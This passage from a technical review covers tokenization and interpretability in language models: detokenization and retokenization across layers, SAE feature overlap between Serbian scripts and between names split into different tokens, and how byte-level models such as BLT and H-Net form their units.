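With this correction, early layers mostly predict very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions but about a third of the final layer's. Almost 80% of these early predictions change by the last layer, so the late revision appears with both lenses.

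Gupta and colleagues also tested the change by activation patching in Pythia-6.9B. They saved the activation just before the model answered a sentiment question with "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. After a patch in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a patch in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the activation already encodes particular output tokens, and the remaining layers do not change them.

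Lad and colleagues tested for residual sharpening by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of a model made its predictions more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the model's depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks. These results fit the proposed sharpening stage, but a layer can make a prediction more confident without removing any features.

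Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The overlap can be large for words split into many tokens. In Busigin and Pinter's measurements, BLOOM is still assembling four-token words just past its midpoint, where prediction ensembling should already have begun.

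### Prediction and suppression neurons

When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its activity. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary item, gives the neuron's direct effect on every possible next token:

$$W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

For most neurons, this list of effects has no clear pattern. Prediction neurons have a few large positive values, which make a small set of tokens more likely, while suppression neurons have a few large negative values, which make a small set less likely. Lad and colleagues identified both kinds automatically, from how extreme the values were and whether the extremes were positive or negative. In all sixteen models, prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and became more common with depth, until suppression neurons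 overtook them near the end.

These neurons show how late layers can raise or lower the probability of particular tokens. They don't by themselves show retokenization, because a model with every whole word in its vocabulary would still have to predict the next token. Evidence for retokenization has to involve a word that the model outputs as several tokens.

### Writing a word in three tokens

Suppose the tokenizer splits *stragglers* into "st", "rag" and "glers". If $c$ is the preceding text, the model's probability of writing these three tokens is

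$$P(\text{st} \mid c)\; P(\text{rag} \mid c, \text{st})\; P(\text{glers} \mid c, \text{st}, \text{rag})$$

At the end of $c$, the model may already represent the whole word, but it can only output "st". That token also begins *storm*, *street* and many other words. It then becomes the next input, and the model must predict "rag". To do so, the model can use attention to retrieve the word from an earlier position, whose activations are still available. It can also infer the word again from the context. The same problem arises after "rag".

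The 2022 paper that introduced the term "detokenization" also describes late neurons that seem to turn word-level representations back into tokens. One neuron in a model's last layer is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely. Another is active on "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model write *nappies* as "n", "app" and "ies". The paper compares such neurons to extra vocabulary items available only after certain tokens.

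These examples come from informal exploration of models with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, and the researchers called their overall picture of the layers preliminary. The examples don't show what drives the neurons. A neuron that raises the probability of "rag" after "st" could be helping to spell out a word already selected within the model, or it could reflect how often the two tokens occur together. Switching the neuron off in contexts that call for *stragglers*, and in others where "st" begins a different word, would help to distinguish these explanations.

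### Is the rest of the word available?

The Patchscopes experiment by Kaplan and colleagues showed that one word-level vector can be enough for a model to write out all of the word's tokens. It did not show which layers converted the vector into tokens, or whether the model forms such a vector before it writes a word in ordinary text.

The expanded vocabulary, which lets the model predict a normally split word in one step, comes closer to ordinary writing. The table shows how often the top prediction was correct when the next word was one of the added words. The original model's prediction counts as correct if it is the word's first piece.

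| Text | Original model: first piece | Expanded model: whole word | Expanded model: first piece or whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 17.1% | 28.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

In Arabic, the expanded model predicted the whole word almost as often as the original predicted its first piece, so the activation that normally produces a first piece must often contain enough information to identify the whole word. In English, the expanded model often still chose the first piece. The new output vectors had their own training, so they may rely on information that the model doesn't normally use to write the second and third pieces.

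The same question applies to answers that span several tokens. Gupta and colleagues had models complete facts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer is "New York City". They recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked each correct token near the top. The first token reached that rank in a much later layer than the second and third, as expected if the model determines the answer once and can then reuse it for the later tokens. However, "City" is also easy to predict after "New York" without any stored answer, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

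*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to test where models keep information about a word they will write later. While models completed rhyming couplets, the experimenters inserted activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme only up to about layer 30. After that, the effect shifted to the line break, and patching it at layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had little effect, while patching the last word remained effective. This suggests that some models move the information closer to where they will use it, while others retrieve it from the earlier position. Either method could keep the remaining pieces of a word such as *stragglers* available, but a rhyme is a much looser constraint than the exact pieces of a word.

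When a word has already occurred in the text, the model can also copy it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses causal interventions to identify two kinds of attention heads that do this. Token induction heads copy text verbatim, one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where its assembled representation is likely to be, and contribute to translation and looser copying. In translation, the output has different tokens from the source, so the model must convert what these heads retrieve into new tokens. The experiments that identify the heads do not show how later layers carry out this conversion.

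Retokenization is less well established than detokenization. Busigin and Pinter used patching experiments to study how models join tokens into a word, but there appears to be no comparable study of how models split a word into tokens for output. One reason may be that almost all research on the internal mechanisms of models uses tasks with a single output token, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). The paper distinguishes next-token patching, which measures how an intervention affects one prediction at a time, from joint-token patching, which measures how it affects the probability of a whole sequence. A test of retokenization needs both, because an intervention could leave the prediction of "st" unchanged and still prevent the model from finishing *stragglers*.

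### Describing a feature by its triggers or by its effects

Researchers can describe a feature by the text that activates it or by what it makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as *trade war* and *bidding war*, which neither would reveal alone.

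Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both approaches on SAE features and neurons from four models. To describe a feature by its triggers, they gave a language model the passages that activated it most strongly. To describe it by its effects, they multiplied its direction $v_f$ by the output matrix and gave the language model the tokens with the highest and lowest scores:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

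Researchers strengthened a feature while the model ran and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. Descriptions based on what triggers a feature better predicted which new sentences would activate it. Descriptions based on a feature's effects were generally better at identifying the text that the model wrote when the feature was strengthened. Combining the two usually gave the best results on both tests.

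A change of tokenizer affects the two kinds of description differently. The scores in $w$ refer to the tokens of one vocabulary, and a model with another tokenizer has an output matrix with different rows. If the new tokenizer splits *stragglers* into "str" and "agglers", no feature can help to write the word by promoting "rag" after "st". In a byte-level model, a feature that promotes *war* would first have to promote the letter "w", which also begins *water* and *window*. A reader could learn almost nothing from its list of promoted tokens, even if the feature still led the model to write about war. The classification of prediction and suppression neurons has the same limitation, because it depends on how a neuron's effects are distributed over a particular vocabulary.

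A description such as "text about business and competition" does not mention tokens, so researchers can give both models the same passages and look for a feature with the same triggers. This works only if the trigger is a property of the text. The trigger for the neuron that is active on "st" includes that token, so it cannot occur in *stragglers* when a tokenizer splits the word into "str" and "agglers".

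Researchers can also compare a feature's effects across vocabularies by looking at longer stretches of output, since two models can both write about war even if their tokenizers split the word into different numbers of tokens. In one test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened a feature, let the model write up to 25 tokens, and asked another language model to match the text to the feature's description.

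## Whether one model uses the same features when a sentence is tokenized differently

The least demanding test of whether features survive a change in tokenization keeps the model and its SAE fixed, changes a sentence's tokens but not its meaning, and compares the features active on the two versions.

Serbian suits this test because its speakers use two alphabets. The word for "book" is *knjiga* in Latin letters and *књига* in Cyrillic, and fixed rules convert one spelling into the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses this conversion to change a sentence's tokens without changing its words. The conversion alters the characters as well as the segmentation, so it changes the input more than splitting the same string differently would. But both spellings occur in ordinary writing, so neither gives the model a sequence as unfamiliar as "show" and "n".

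### The same sentence in two alphabets

The test used 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne translated them from English into Serbian Cyrillic by machine, converted the result to Latin letters, and ran all the versions through five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection supplied SAEs with 65,536 features each. At three or four layers per model, Karne listed the features whose strength at the sentence's last token exceeded 0.1. The overlap between two such lists, $A$ and $B$, is their Jaccard similarity:

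$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard values look low because they divide by all the features active on either sentence. If both lists have $n$ features and $k$ of them are the same, then $J = k/(2n-k)$, and the share of features in common is

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

The table gives the averages over all models and layers. The percentages are approximate, because the lists are not always equally long.

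| Pair of sentences | Mean Jaccard | Features in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 | 73% |
| Paraphrases, same script | 0.54 | 70% |
| Paraphrases, different scripts | 0.47 | 64% |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.31 | 47% |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 | 44% |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 | 32% |

When the same sentence is written in two scripts, 73% of the features are the same. Unrelated sentences in different scripts already have 44% in common, so the relevant result is the increase from 44% to 73%. Script has little effect, since unrelated sentences have only slightly more features in common when they are in the same script.

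Karne concludes that a change of script affects the features less than a change of wording, which is true of the three larger models but not of the smallest. In the 270M model, the same sentence in two scripts had a feature overlap of 0.50, while paraphrases in the same script reached 0.60 in Latin and 0.63 in Cyrillic. The 1B model showed little difference between the two kinds of change. In the 27B model, the overlap between scripts rose to 0.65, and the overlap between paraphrases fell to about 0.50. Unrelated sentences in different scripts had an overlap of 0.42 in the 270M model, only slightly less than the same sentence in two scripts, and 0.21 in the 27B model.

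### What the last token can show

The two scripts use the same punctuation marks and digits, so they may share some tokens, although Karne describes them as sharing none. That description is plausible for words, because the letters are different characters. But Karne read the features only at the last token, which is the same in both versions if the sentence ends in a full stop that the tokenizer treats as a separate token. Karne compares the two versions' token counts in an appendix but doesn't identify the last token. In a follow-up with the same method, nearly all of the twenty complete English examples end in a full stop, so the Serbian versions probably do too.

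The full stop that both versions share cannot explain the whole result, because unrelated sentences would also end in one and their overlap was only 0.28. The full stop would help explain why that baseline is not lower, since features for the end of a sentence would be active every time. The additional overlap between two versions of one sentence must come from the earlier words, because attention carries information about them to the last position.

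The test therefore compares the information the model has accumulated by the end of a sentence, not the features at individual words, where the tokens differ. A feature for books could be active on *knjiga* but not on *књига*, and the feature lists at the full stop might still be similar. In the follow-up, Karne also tried averaging over all positions. The script still mattered less than the wording, but the results varied erratically between layers and did not clearly separate related sentences from unrelated ones.

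Training could also have taught the model that the two spellings are equivalent, since Serbian text is common in both scripts. Karne argues against memorisation from the overlap of 0.47 between an original in one script and a paraphrase in the other, a pair that would rarely appear together in training. This makes it unlikely that the model memorised matching sentences, but it could still have learned the correspondence word by word. A paraphrase in the other script would then differ from one in the same script only by a familiar change of spelling.

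The results support a limited form of independence from tokenization, in which one model can activate many of the same features from two sets of tokens that appeared in its training data. They do not show that the features would have formed with another vocabulary, because every model tested used the Gemma tokenizer.

A feature survives only if it also has the same effect on the model's output, which an overlap of active features doesn't measure. An experimenter could copy one feature's activation from the Latin run into a run on an unrelated Cyrillic sentence, and check whether the output changes as it does when the activation is copied from a Cyrillic run. Karne leaves such causal tests to future work.

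### More sentences, and labels that fail

The follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), is a larger and more careful version of the test. It used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones. The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features at every layer.

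Serbian sentences written in two scripts had an average overlap of 0.73, which means the two versions shared about 84% of their features. At layer 31, where about 22 features were active on each text, that would be roughly 19 features. The overlap was 0.63 for English paraphrases and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. When the language, script and wording all changed, it was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Some features therefore respond to content across very different token sequences, but most of the overlap between scripts depends on more than meaning.

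With Llama-3.1-8B and a different set of SAEs, the overlap between scripts was only 0.48. The tokenizer, model and SAEs all changed, so this lower figure doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

Karne also tried to rule out tokenization as an influence on the results. The Cyrillic versions averaged 45.0 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, but the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap across sentence pairs. This shows that the number of extra tokens matters little. It doesn't measure the effect of segmentation itself, because the words are split into different tokens in every pair, even when the counts are equal. The study has no sentence pairs with unchanged tokens for comparison.

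The second half of the follow-up examines individual features. Karne took their labels from Neuronpedia, an online directory of features. Each label is a short description, such as "musical instruments", that a language model writes based on the text that activates the feature. The test included only features whose labels described content and that were active on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase. The miss rate is how often such a feature was inactive on another version of that sentence.

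| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 40, for example, the feature labelled "musical instruments" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about moving a bow, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The feature labelled "banking and financial institutions" was active on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about changing money at a bank, but not on the Serbian Latin version.

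Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian, which gave rewordings in those languages an advantage over Serbian. The gap between Serbian and the other languages partly reflects this choice, so Karne treats its size as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to choose the features. The scripts' miss rates are almost equal at layer 16 and differ by nine percentage points at layer 53. For these features, then, the influence of spelling grows with depth, whereas it would shrink if the model gradually removed it.

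Karne attributes the gap to training data, because Serbian is rare on the web and a 2016 estimate puts about 70% of it there in Latin script. Segmentation could also contribute, since the Gemma tokenizer uses 2.26 tokens per word for the Cyrillic versions and 1.98 for the Latin ones. Spellings that are rarer in the training data are usually also split into more tokens, so the Serbian data cannot separate these two causes.

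Not every miss means that a feature failed to detect its concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, something outside the label had activated the feature in English and Russian. A broader feature might also have replaced the missing one without losing content. The complete lists can therefore overlap heavily even though individual features fail, but a researcher who follows one labelled feature cannot assume that it will be active in both scripts.

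### Names with one token or several

Within one language, tokenizers also split some first names but not others. For example, a tokenizer may have a single token for *Emily* but split *Emilee* into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 497,583 first names with twelve tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all twelve, and 23,095 were single tokens in at least one. In a smaller sample of frequent names, 64.8% of the names associated with non-Hispanic white men were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with non-Hispanic Black women.

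To test whether this difference can be detected inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token for Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, and the other was two or three tokens. Both names in a pair were associated with the same gender and ethnic group, and they were similar in length and in frequency among Florida voters. Nayeem and Rafiei used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers for the measurement, and the other half to test the measurement.

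The prompts described an applicant or patient and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". At an intermediate layer, Nayeem and Rafiei converted the activation into probabilities for a few relevant adjectives and calculated a score:

$$S = \sum_a P(a)\, w_a$$

The weight $w_a$ expresses the adjective's meaning on a scale from −5 to 5. For a fellowship application, *excellent* has a weight of 5.00, *promising* 0.94 and *lacking* −3.13. For a medical assessment the signs are reversed, so *worried* has a weight of 4.06 and a higher score means greater concern. The gap is the score for the single-token name minus the score for the split name, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

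| Task | Average gap, three models | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average gap at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Medical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

All four average gaps are positive, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Without the weights, they correspond to a probability shift of only 0.022 to 0.027. Qwen accounts for most of the averages, and the gaps in the other two models are very small. The measure may explain some of this difference between models, because a model that gives these adjectives little probability at the chosen layer cannot produce a large gap.

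In an extension to eight models, 23 of the 32 combinations of model and task had positive average gaps, and 20 of these had confidence intervals above zero. The fellowship task was the most consistent, with clearly positive gaps in seven models, while lending had them in only three. Some gaps were clearly negative: OLMo's for lending, Gemma-3-4B's for hiring (though only slightly), and Aya's and Ministral's for medical concern. Even within one model, the result depends on where researchers measure it. Qwen's lending gap was 0.154 at layer 18 in the main analysis but −0.070, which is not clearly different from zero, at layer 30 in the extension. The extension also used somewhat different adjectives and names.

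By the output, the average gap had almost disappeared for fellowships and had become negative for hiring and medical concern. A difference at an intermediate layer therefore doesn't predict which name the model's output will favour.

The gaps don't depend on a few names. Nayeem and Rafiei found that averages from the first half of the pairs closely predicted those from the second half, with a correlation of 0.992 across models, tasks and amounts of evidence in the prompt. They also added a direction for the relevant concept, such as competence, to one name's activations and subtracted it from the other's. This shifted a later choice between two candidates in all three main models. The experiment shows that the models can use such a direction, but not that segmentation normally produces the difference, because the researchers imposed it themselves.

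The study's main weakness is that it compares different names, not one name segmented in two ways. Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name occurred in a model's training data, and they present segmentation as a predictor, not an isolated cause. Matching names by their frequency among voters doesn't control for their frequency in text, which is usually what makes a name a single token. A famous person can make a name common in books and news without making it common in Florida. The model may then represent that name differently because its training data contains more about people who have it. The Serbian comparison has the same confound, so the study is suggestive evidence for the artifact hypothesis at most. The study also measures probabilities for adjectives, which don't show which features differ between the names.

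### Unusual segmentations of the same word

Comparing several splits of the same word avoids the differences in meaning and frequency between names. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, did this for the 10,000 most frequent tokens in a vocabulary. They made 50 unusual segmentations of each and compared the resulting vectors at every layer, after scaling them to the same length. The average distance was smaller in models trained on varied segmentations than in models trained only on canonical ones. Some of segmentation's effect on a model's activations therefore comes from unfamiliarity, and training can reduce it. This distance doesn't identify the features responsible, and neither does canonicity, which compares a split word with its intact form. Two vectors can be close even though one small feature is missing, or far apart because of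 a single strong feature unrelated to the word's meaning.

The effect of a different tokenization on behaviour also depends on training. Steger and colleagues trained a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When trained with the standard tokenization, the model had an accuracy of 94.0% on questions tokenized that way and 29.8 percentage points lower on randomly segmented ones. Training with moderately varied tokenizations reduced this drop to as little as half a percentage point.

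Larger instruction-tuned models often need no such training. On 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the text was segmented randomly, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When the text was split into single characters, these figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Most of the information needed for the tasks evidently remains available, at least in the stronger models.

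Models without instruction training reacted differently to text split into characters. They often continued it with misspelled words, such as "hoome" for *home*, while still responding to its subject. *Broken Tokens?* argues that both kinds of model understand the text but treat it as misspelled, and that only the models without instruction training go on to imitate the misspellings. If so, features for a text's meaning can survive an unusual segmentation while other features respond to the segmentation itself. An SAE could test this directly, because a feature for misspellings should then activate on correctly spelled text split into characters.

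## What language models learn from raw bytes

Tests on one trained subword model cannot show whether its features would have formed without the tokenizer. A model trained on raw bytes from the start has no subword vocabulary, so any features it develops for words and phrases cannot come from one.

Byte-level models follow two designs. A flat byte transformer is structured like an ordinary language model and keeps one vector per byte in every layer. The model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with ByT5's tokenizer is flat. Flat models need a lot of compute because a text has about four times as many bytes as subword tokens and the large MLPs run at every position. Other models therefore group bytes internally. A small encoder reads the bytes, a large main network processes one vector per group, and a small decoder predicts the next bytes.

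Word-like units are much stronger evidence for the independence hypothesis in a flat model than in a model with built-in grouping, because a flat model doesn't have to form units at all. A model with built-in grouping has to form units of some kind, and only their boundaries can vary. The flat model must also have learned from bytes throughout, because a subword model later converted to bytes starts with weights adapted to tokens.

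### Where the Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, introduced a model (BLT for short) that groups bytes into patches according to how predictable they are. They first trained a small byte-level language model on the same data. At each position $i$, this model assigns a probability $p_e$ to every possible value $v$ of the next byte, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

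$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\, \log p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

The entropy is zero if the small model assigns a probability of 1 to a single value for the next byte, and highest if it assigns every value the same probability. BLT starts a new patch wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold $\theta_g$. A variant of the rule starts a patch wherever the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next.

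The first byte of a word is usually the hardest to predict. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", many answers are possible, but after "M", the rest of *Mozart* is easy to predict. Since a new patch starts where the entropy of the next byte exceeds a threshold, patches tend to start at the beginnings of words. They can also start inside a word. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the entropy exceeds the threshold at the "G" of *George R.R. Martin* and again at the "e". The "G" becomes a patch by itself, and the next patch is "eorge R.R. Martin", because the rest of the name is easy to predict after "Ge".

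The threshold controls the average length of a patch. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where patches average about four bytes, close to the average token lengths that Pagnoni and colleagues give for Llama 2 (3.7 bytes) and Llama 3 (4.4 bytes). The designers chose this patch length, so the similarity is not evidence of which units a model would form by itself.

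Unlike tokens, patches have no fixed vocabulary, so any string of bytes can be a patch, and the same word can have different boundaries in different contexts. A patch boundary also depends only on the preceding text, because BLT has to place the boundary before generating what follows. In BPE, later text can change where a string is split. With the sixteen-symbol vocabulary built from *low*, *lower*, *newest* and *widest*, BPE splits "lowe" into "low" and "e", but in *lowest* the same "e" is part of "est·".

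For each byte, BLT's encoder adds vectors for the sequences of three to eight bytes ending there to the byte's own vector. It then combines the bytes of each patch into one vector. The main network processes only these patch vectors, so its features are features of patches. They could still depend on how the text is divided into patches, even though BLT has no tokenizer.

### How H-Net learns its boundaries

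BLT takes its boundaries from a separate model. In H-Net, which comes from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, the same training that teaches the network to predict text also adjusts the boundaries. H-Net compares the encoder's vectors for neighbouring bytes and calculates a boundary probability:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t^\top k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert\, \lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

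Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are the vectors at the current and preceding bytes, each after a learned transformation. The fraction is their cosine similarity. The probability $p_t$ is 0 if the two point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. H-Net starts a new chunk (a group of bytes) wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5.

A boundary is either present or absent, so a slight change in $p_t$ would normally leave the output unchanged and give training nothing to work with. H-Net avoids this by blending each uncertain chunk with the one before it:

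$$\bar{z}_t = P_t\, \hat{z}_t + (1 - P_t)\, \bar{z}_{t-1}$$

The main network's output for chunk $t$ is $\hat{z}_t$, and $P_t$ is the probability of the boundary that began the chunk. The chunk keeps its own output if $P_t$ is 1, but part of the previous output carries over if $P_t$ is lower. Small changes in the boundary probabilities therefore change the predictions slightly, so training can adjust where the boundaries fall.

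Prediction alone does not determine a useful chunk length, because the model might keep nearly every byte separate or compress the text too much. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that steers it towards one chunk per $N$ bytes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)\,FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big)$$

$F$ is the share of bytes that start a chunk, and $G$ is the average boundary probability. A penalty during training pushes both toward $1/N$, where $N$ is the target average number of bytes per chunk. Hwang and colleagues set $N$ to 6 for the version with one level of grouping, and the trained models averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per chunk. The GPT-2 tokenizer, which uses BPE, averages 4.6 bytes per token on the same kind of text. Hwang and colleagues describe this similarity as a natural convergence on the resolution of BPE. The models did settle below their target, but the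 penalty kept them in that range, so what they learned about text only partly explains the similar length.

The positions of the boundaries are better evidence. On English text, H-Net placed most of them at spaces without being given a rule to do so. When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces, it often still separated the words. In a version with two levels of grouping, the second-level units were larger, averaging about seven bytes, and included *the backbone* and *such as*.

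H-Net's design favours boundaries of this kind to some extent. The formula for $p_t$ is based on the assumption that a boundary belongs where neighbouring vectors differ. Hwang and colleagues say that comparing neighbouring vectors helps the model find spaces and word pieces, and they report that the boundaries make more sense to a reader with this comparison than without it.

### Copying words without spaces

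Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, looked for similar grouping in a model with no built-in hierarchy. They trained a byte-level model with about one billion parameters and 28 layers, and a subword model of similar size with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They conclude that the byte model forms local units much as an external tokenizer would.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the byte model could copy a string. They wrote ten six-word phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", and made a second version of each without spaces. Each prompt contained a phrase, an instruction to copy it, and then the phrase again. For each byte of the second copy, they recorded which bytes of the first the model attended to, averaging attention over all phrases and attention heads.

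When the model copied a string of words, attention in the intermediate layers was concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, rather than moving forward one position with each letter. Several consecutive bytes of the copy attended to the same position. The pattern also appeared when the words were separated by spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and".

This resembles detokenization in a subword model. But the evidence is a set of attention maps, with no measurement of how much attention falls on word ends. The maps also show only how attention to the source string is divided among its positions, not how strongly the model relied on that string overall.

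The model also had help with grouping. Besides the vector for the current byte, its input at every position includes vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{5}\left[E(x_i) + \sum_{n=5}^{8} E_n\big(\mathrm{Hash}(x_{i-n+1:i})\big)\right]$$

$E$ is the table of byte vectors. A hash function assigns each longer string to one of 32,768 entries in the table $E_n$ for strings of its length $n$, so unrelated strings can share an entry.

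All the words in the copying test have exactly five letters, so at the "t" of *quiet* the model looks up an entry for the complete word before the first layer runs. One position later, with the spaces removed, it looks up "uietb", a string that was rare in its training data. The ends of these words may therefore stand out in the input itself. A test with four-letter or nine-letter words would be more informative, because without spaces none of the tables has an entry for exactly one such word.

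Two other choices encourage the model to combine neighbouring bytes. During the first 30% of training updates, Wang and colleagues averaged the input vectors of every four consecutive bytes and trained the model to predict the next four as an unordered group. Because these groups have a fixed length and ignore word boundaries, the model cannot learn from them where words end, but it does learn to work with averages. Three quarters of the model's layers also replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text. Wang and colleagues widened its filter, which mixes nearby positions, from four positions in the subword model to sixteen in the byte model.

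The researchers added the hashed vectors and the averaging phase because the standard training recipe works poorly on bytes. They measured how both affect prediction, but did not repeat the copying test without them, so the claim that word-like units emerge unaided remains untested. The result shows that a flat transformer can gather information near word ends when its inputs and early training favour local combinations.

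### Averaging spans in the late layers

Attention maps show where a model reads information, but not whether that information is enough for later layers. Wang and colleagues therefore made some layers of the trained model process a shorter sequence.

Wang and colleagues first divided each prompt into spans. A separate byte-level model with 200 million parameters calculated how surprising each byte was, and the most surprising bytes started new spans. BLT's rule is slightly different because it uses the uncertainty before each byte rather than the surprise at the actual byte. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that spans averaged about four bytes.

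The 1B model then processed the prompt normally up to a chosen layer. At that point, they averaged the vectors in each span $P_j$:

$$z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|} \sum_{i \in P_j} h_i$$

The chosen layers processed only these averages. Wang and colleagues then added the resulting change $\Delta_j$ to the original byte vectors, using the most recently completed span for each byte so that no information from later text could leak in:

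$$\hat{h}_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

When Wang and colleagues applied this averaging in layers 21 to 27, the byte model's scores stayed close to normal on language and image tasks. Scores fell when the averaging started in earlier layers, and clearly recovered only when it started at about layer 17 or later. The subword model lost much of its performance wherever they applied the method. They conclude that tolerance of this compression is specific to the byte model, not a general effect of averaging.

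The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two models had to compress very different amounts of text per span. According to the appendix, the method reduces the number of tokens to a quarter in both models, so an average span has four tokens. That is four bytes in the byte model, where each token is one byte, but about $4 \times 4.56 \approx 18$ bytes in the subword model, whose tokenizer averages 4.56 bytes per token. In the phrase about birds, a span of roughly average length would be "quie" in the byte model and "quiet birds cross" in the subword model.

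After averaging, the byte model has about one position for every four bytes, which is similar to the subword model's resolution before any averaging. A fair control would give the byte model spans of about 18 bytes, or compare its compressed version with the unmodified subword model. The models also differ in training, since only the byte model had an early phase on averaged groups of four.

Many of Wang and colleagues' spans must also be shorter than a word, since English text averages about six bytes per group when Hwang and colleagues divide it at spaces. Wang and colleagues did not test whether fixed groups of four bytes would work equally well. If fixed groups did, the result would show that neighbouring byte vectors are similar enough to average, not that the model has organised them into units. The spans also come from another model, so the experiment does not show which boundaries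 the 1B model itself would use.

The scores may also have stayed stable because layers 21 to 27 contribute little to these tasks. The original byte vectors bypass the compressed layers, so the model keeps everything it has computed by layer 20. Lad and colleagues found that subword models retain most of their accuracy when one layer is removed, though removing seven might reduce it more. Wang and colleagues report no scores with layers 21 to 27 removed, so the stable scores could mean either that the averages carry enough information or that the model hardly needs these layers to answer the questions.

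The depth of the stable region also fits poorly with the idea that the middle layers work on words. In Lad and colleagues' account, features for meaning develop before the last quarter of a transformer, which mainly computes the next prediction. The byte model's middle layers, where such features would be most likely, were less tolerant of averaging, so they may still depend on information in individual bytes.

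### Whether text has one natural segmentation

If every successful model divided text the same way, the units would probably reflect the text more than the method. Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of grouping bytes in models trained on the same data with nearly the same amount of computation per byte. The table gives their results for the smaller of two model sizes. Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

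| Grouping | Average bytes per group | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat byte transformer) | 1.0 | 0.859 |
| Every six bytes | 6.0 | 0.780 |
| At spaces and similar bytes | 6.0 | 0.755 |
| Learned by H-Net, one level | 4.8 | 0.755 |
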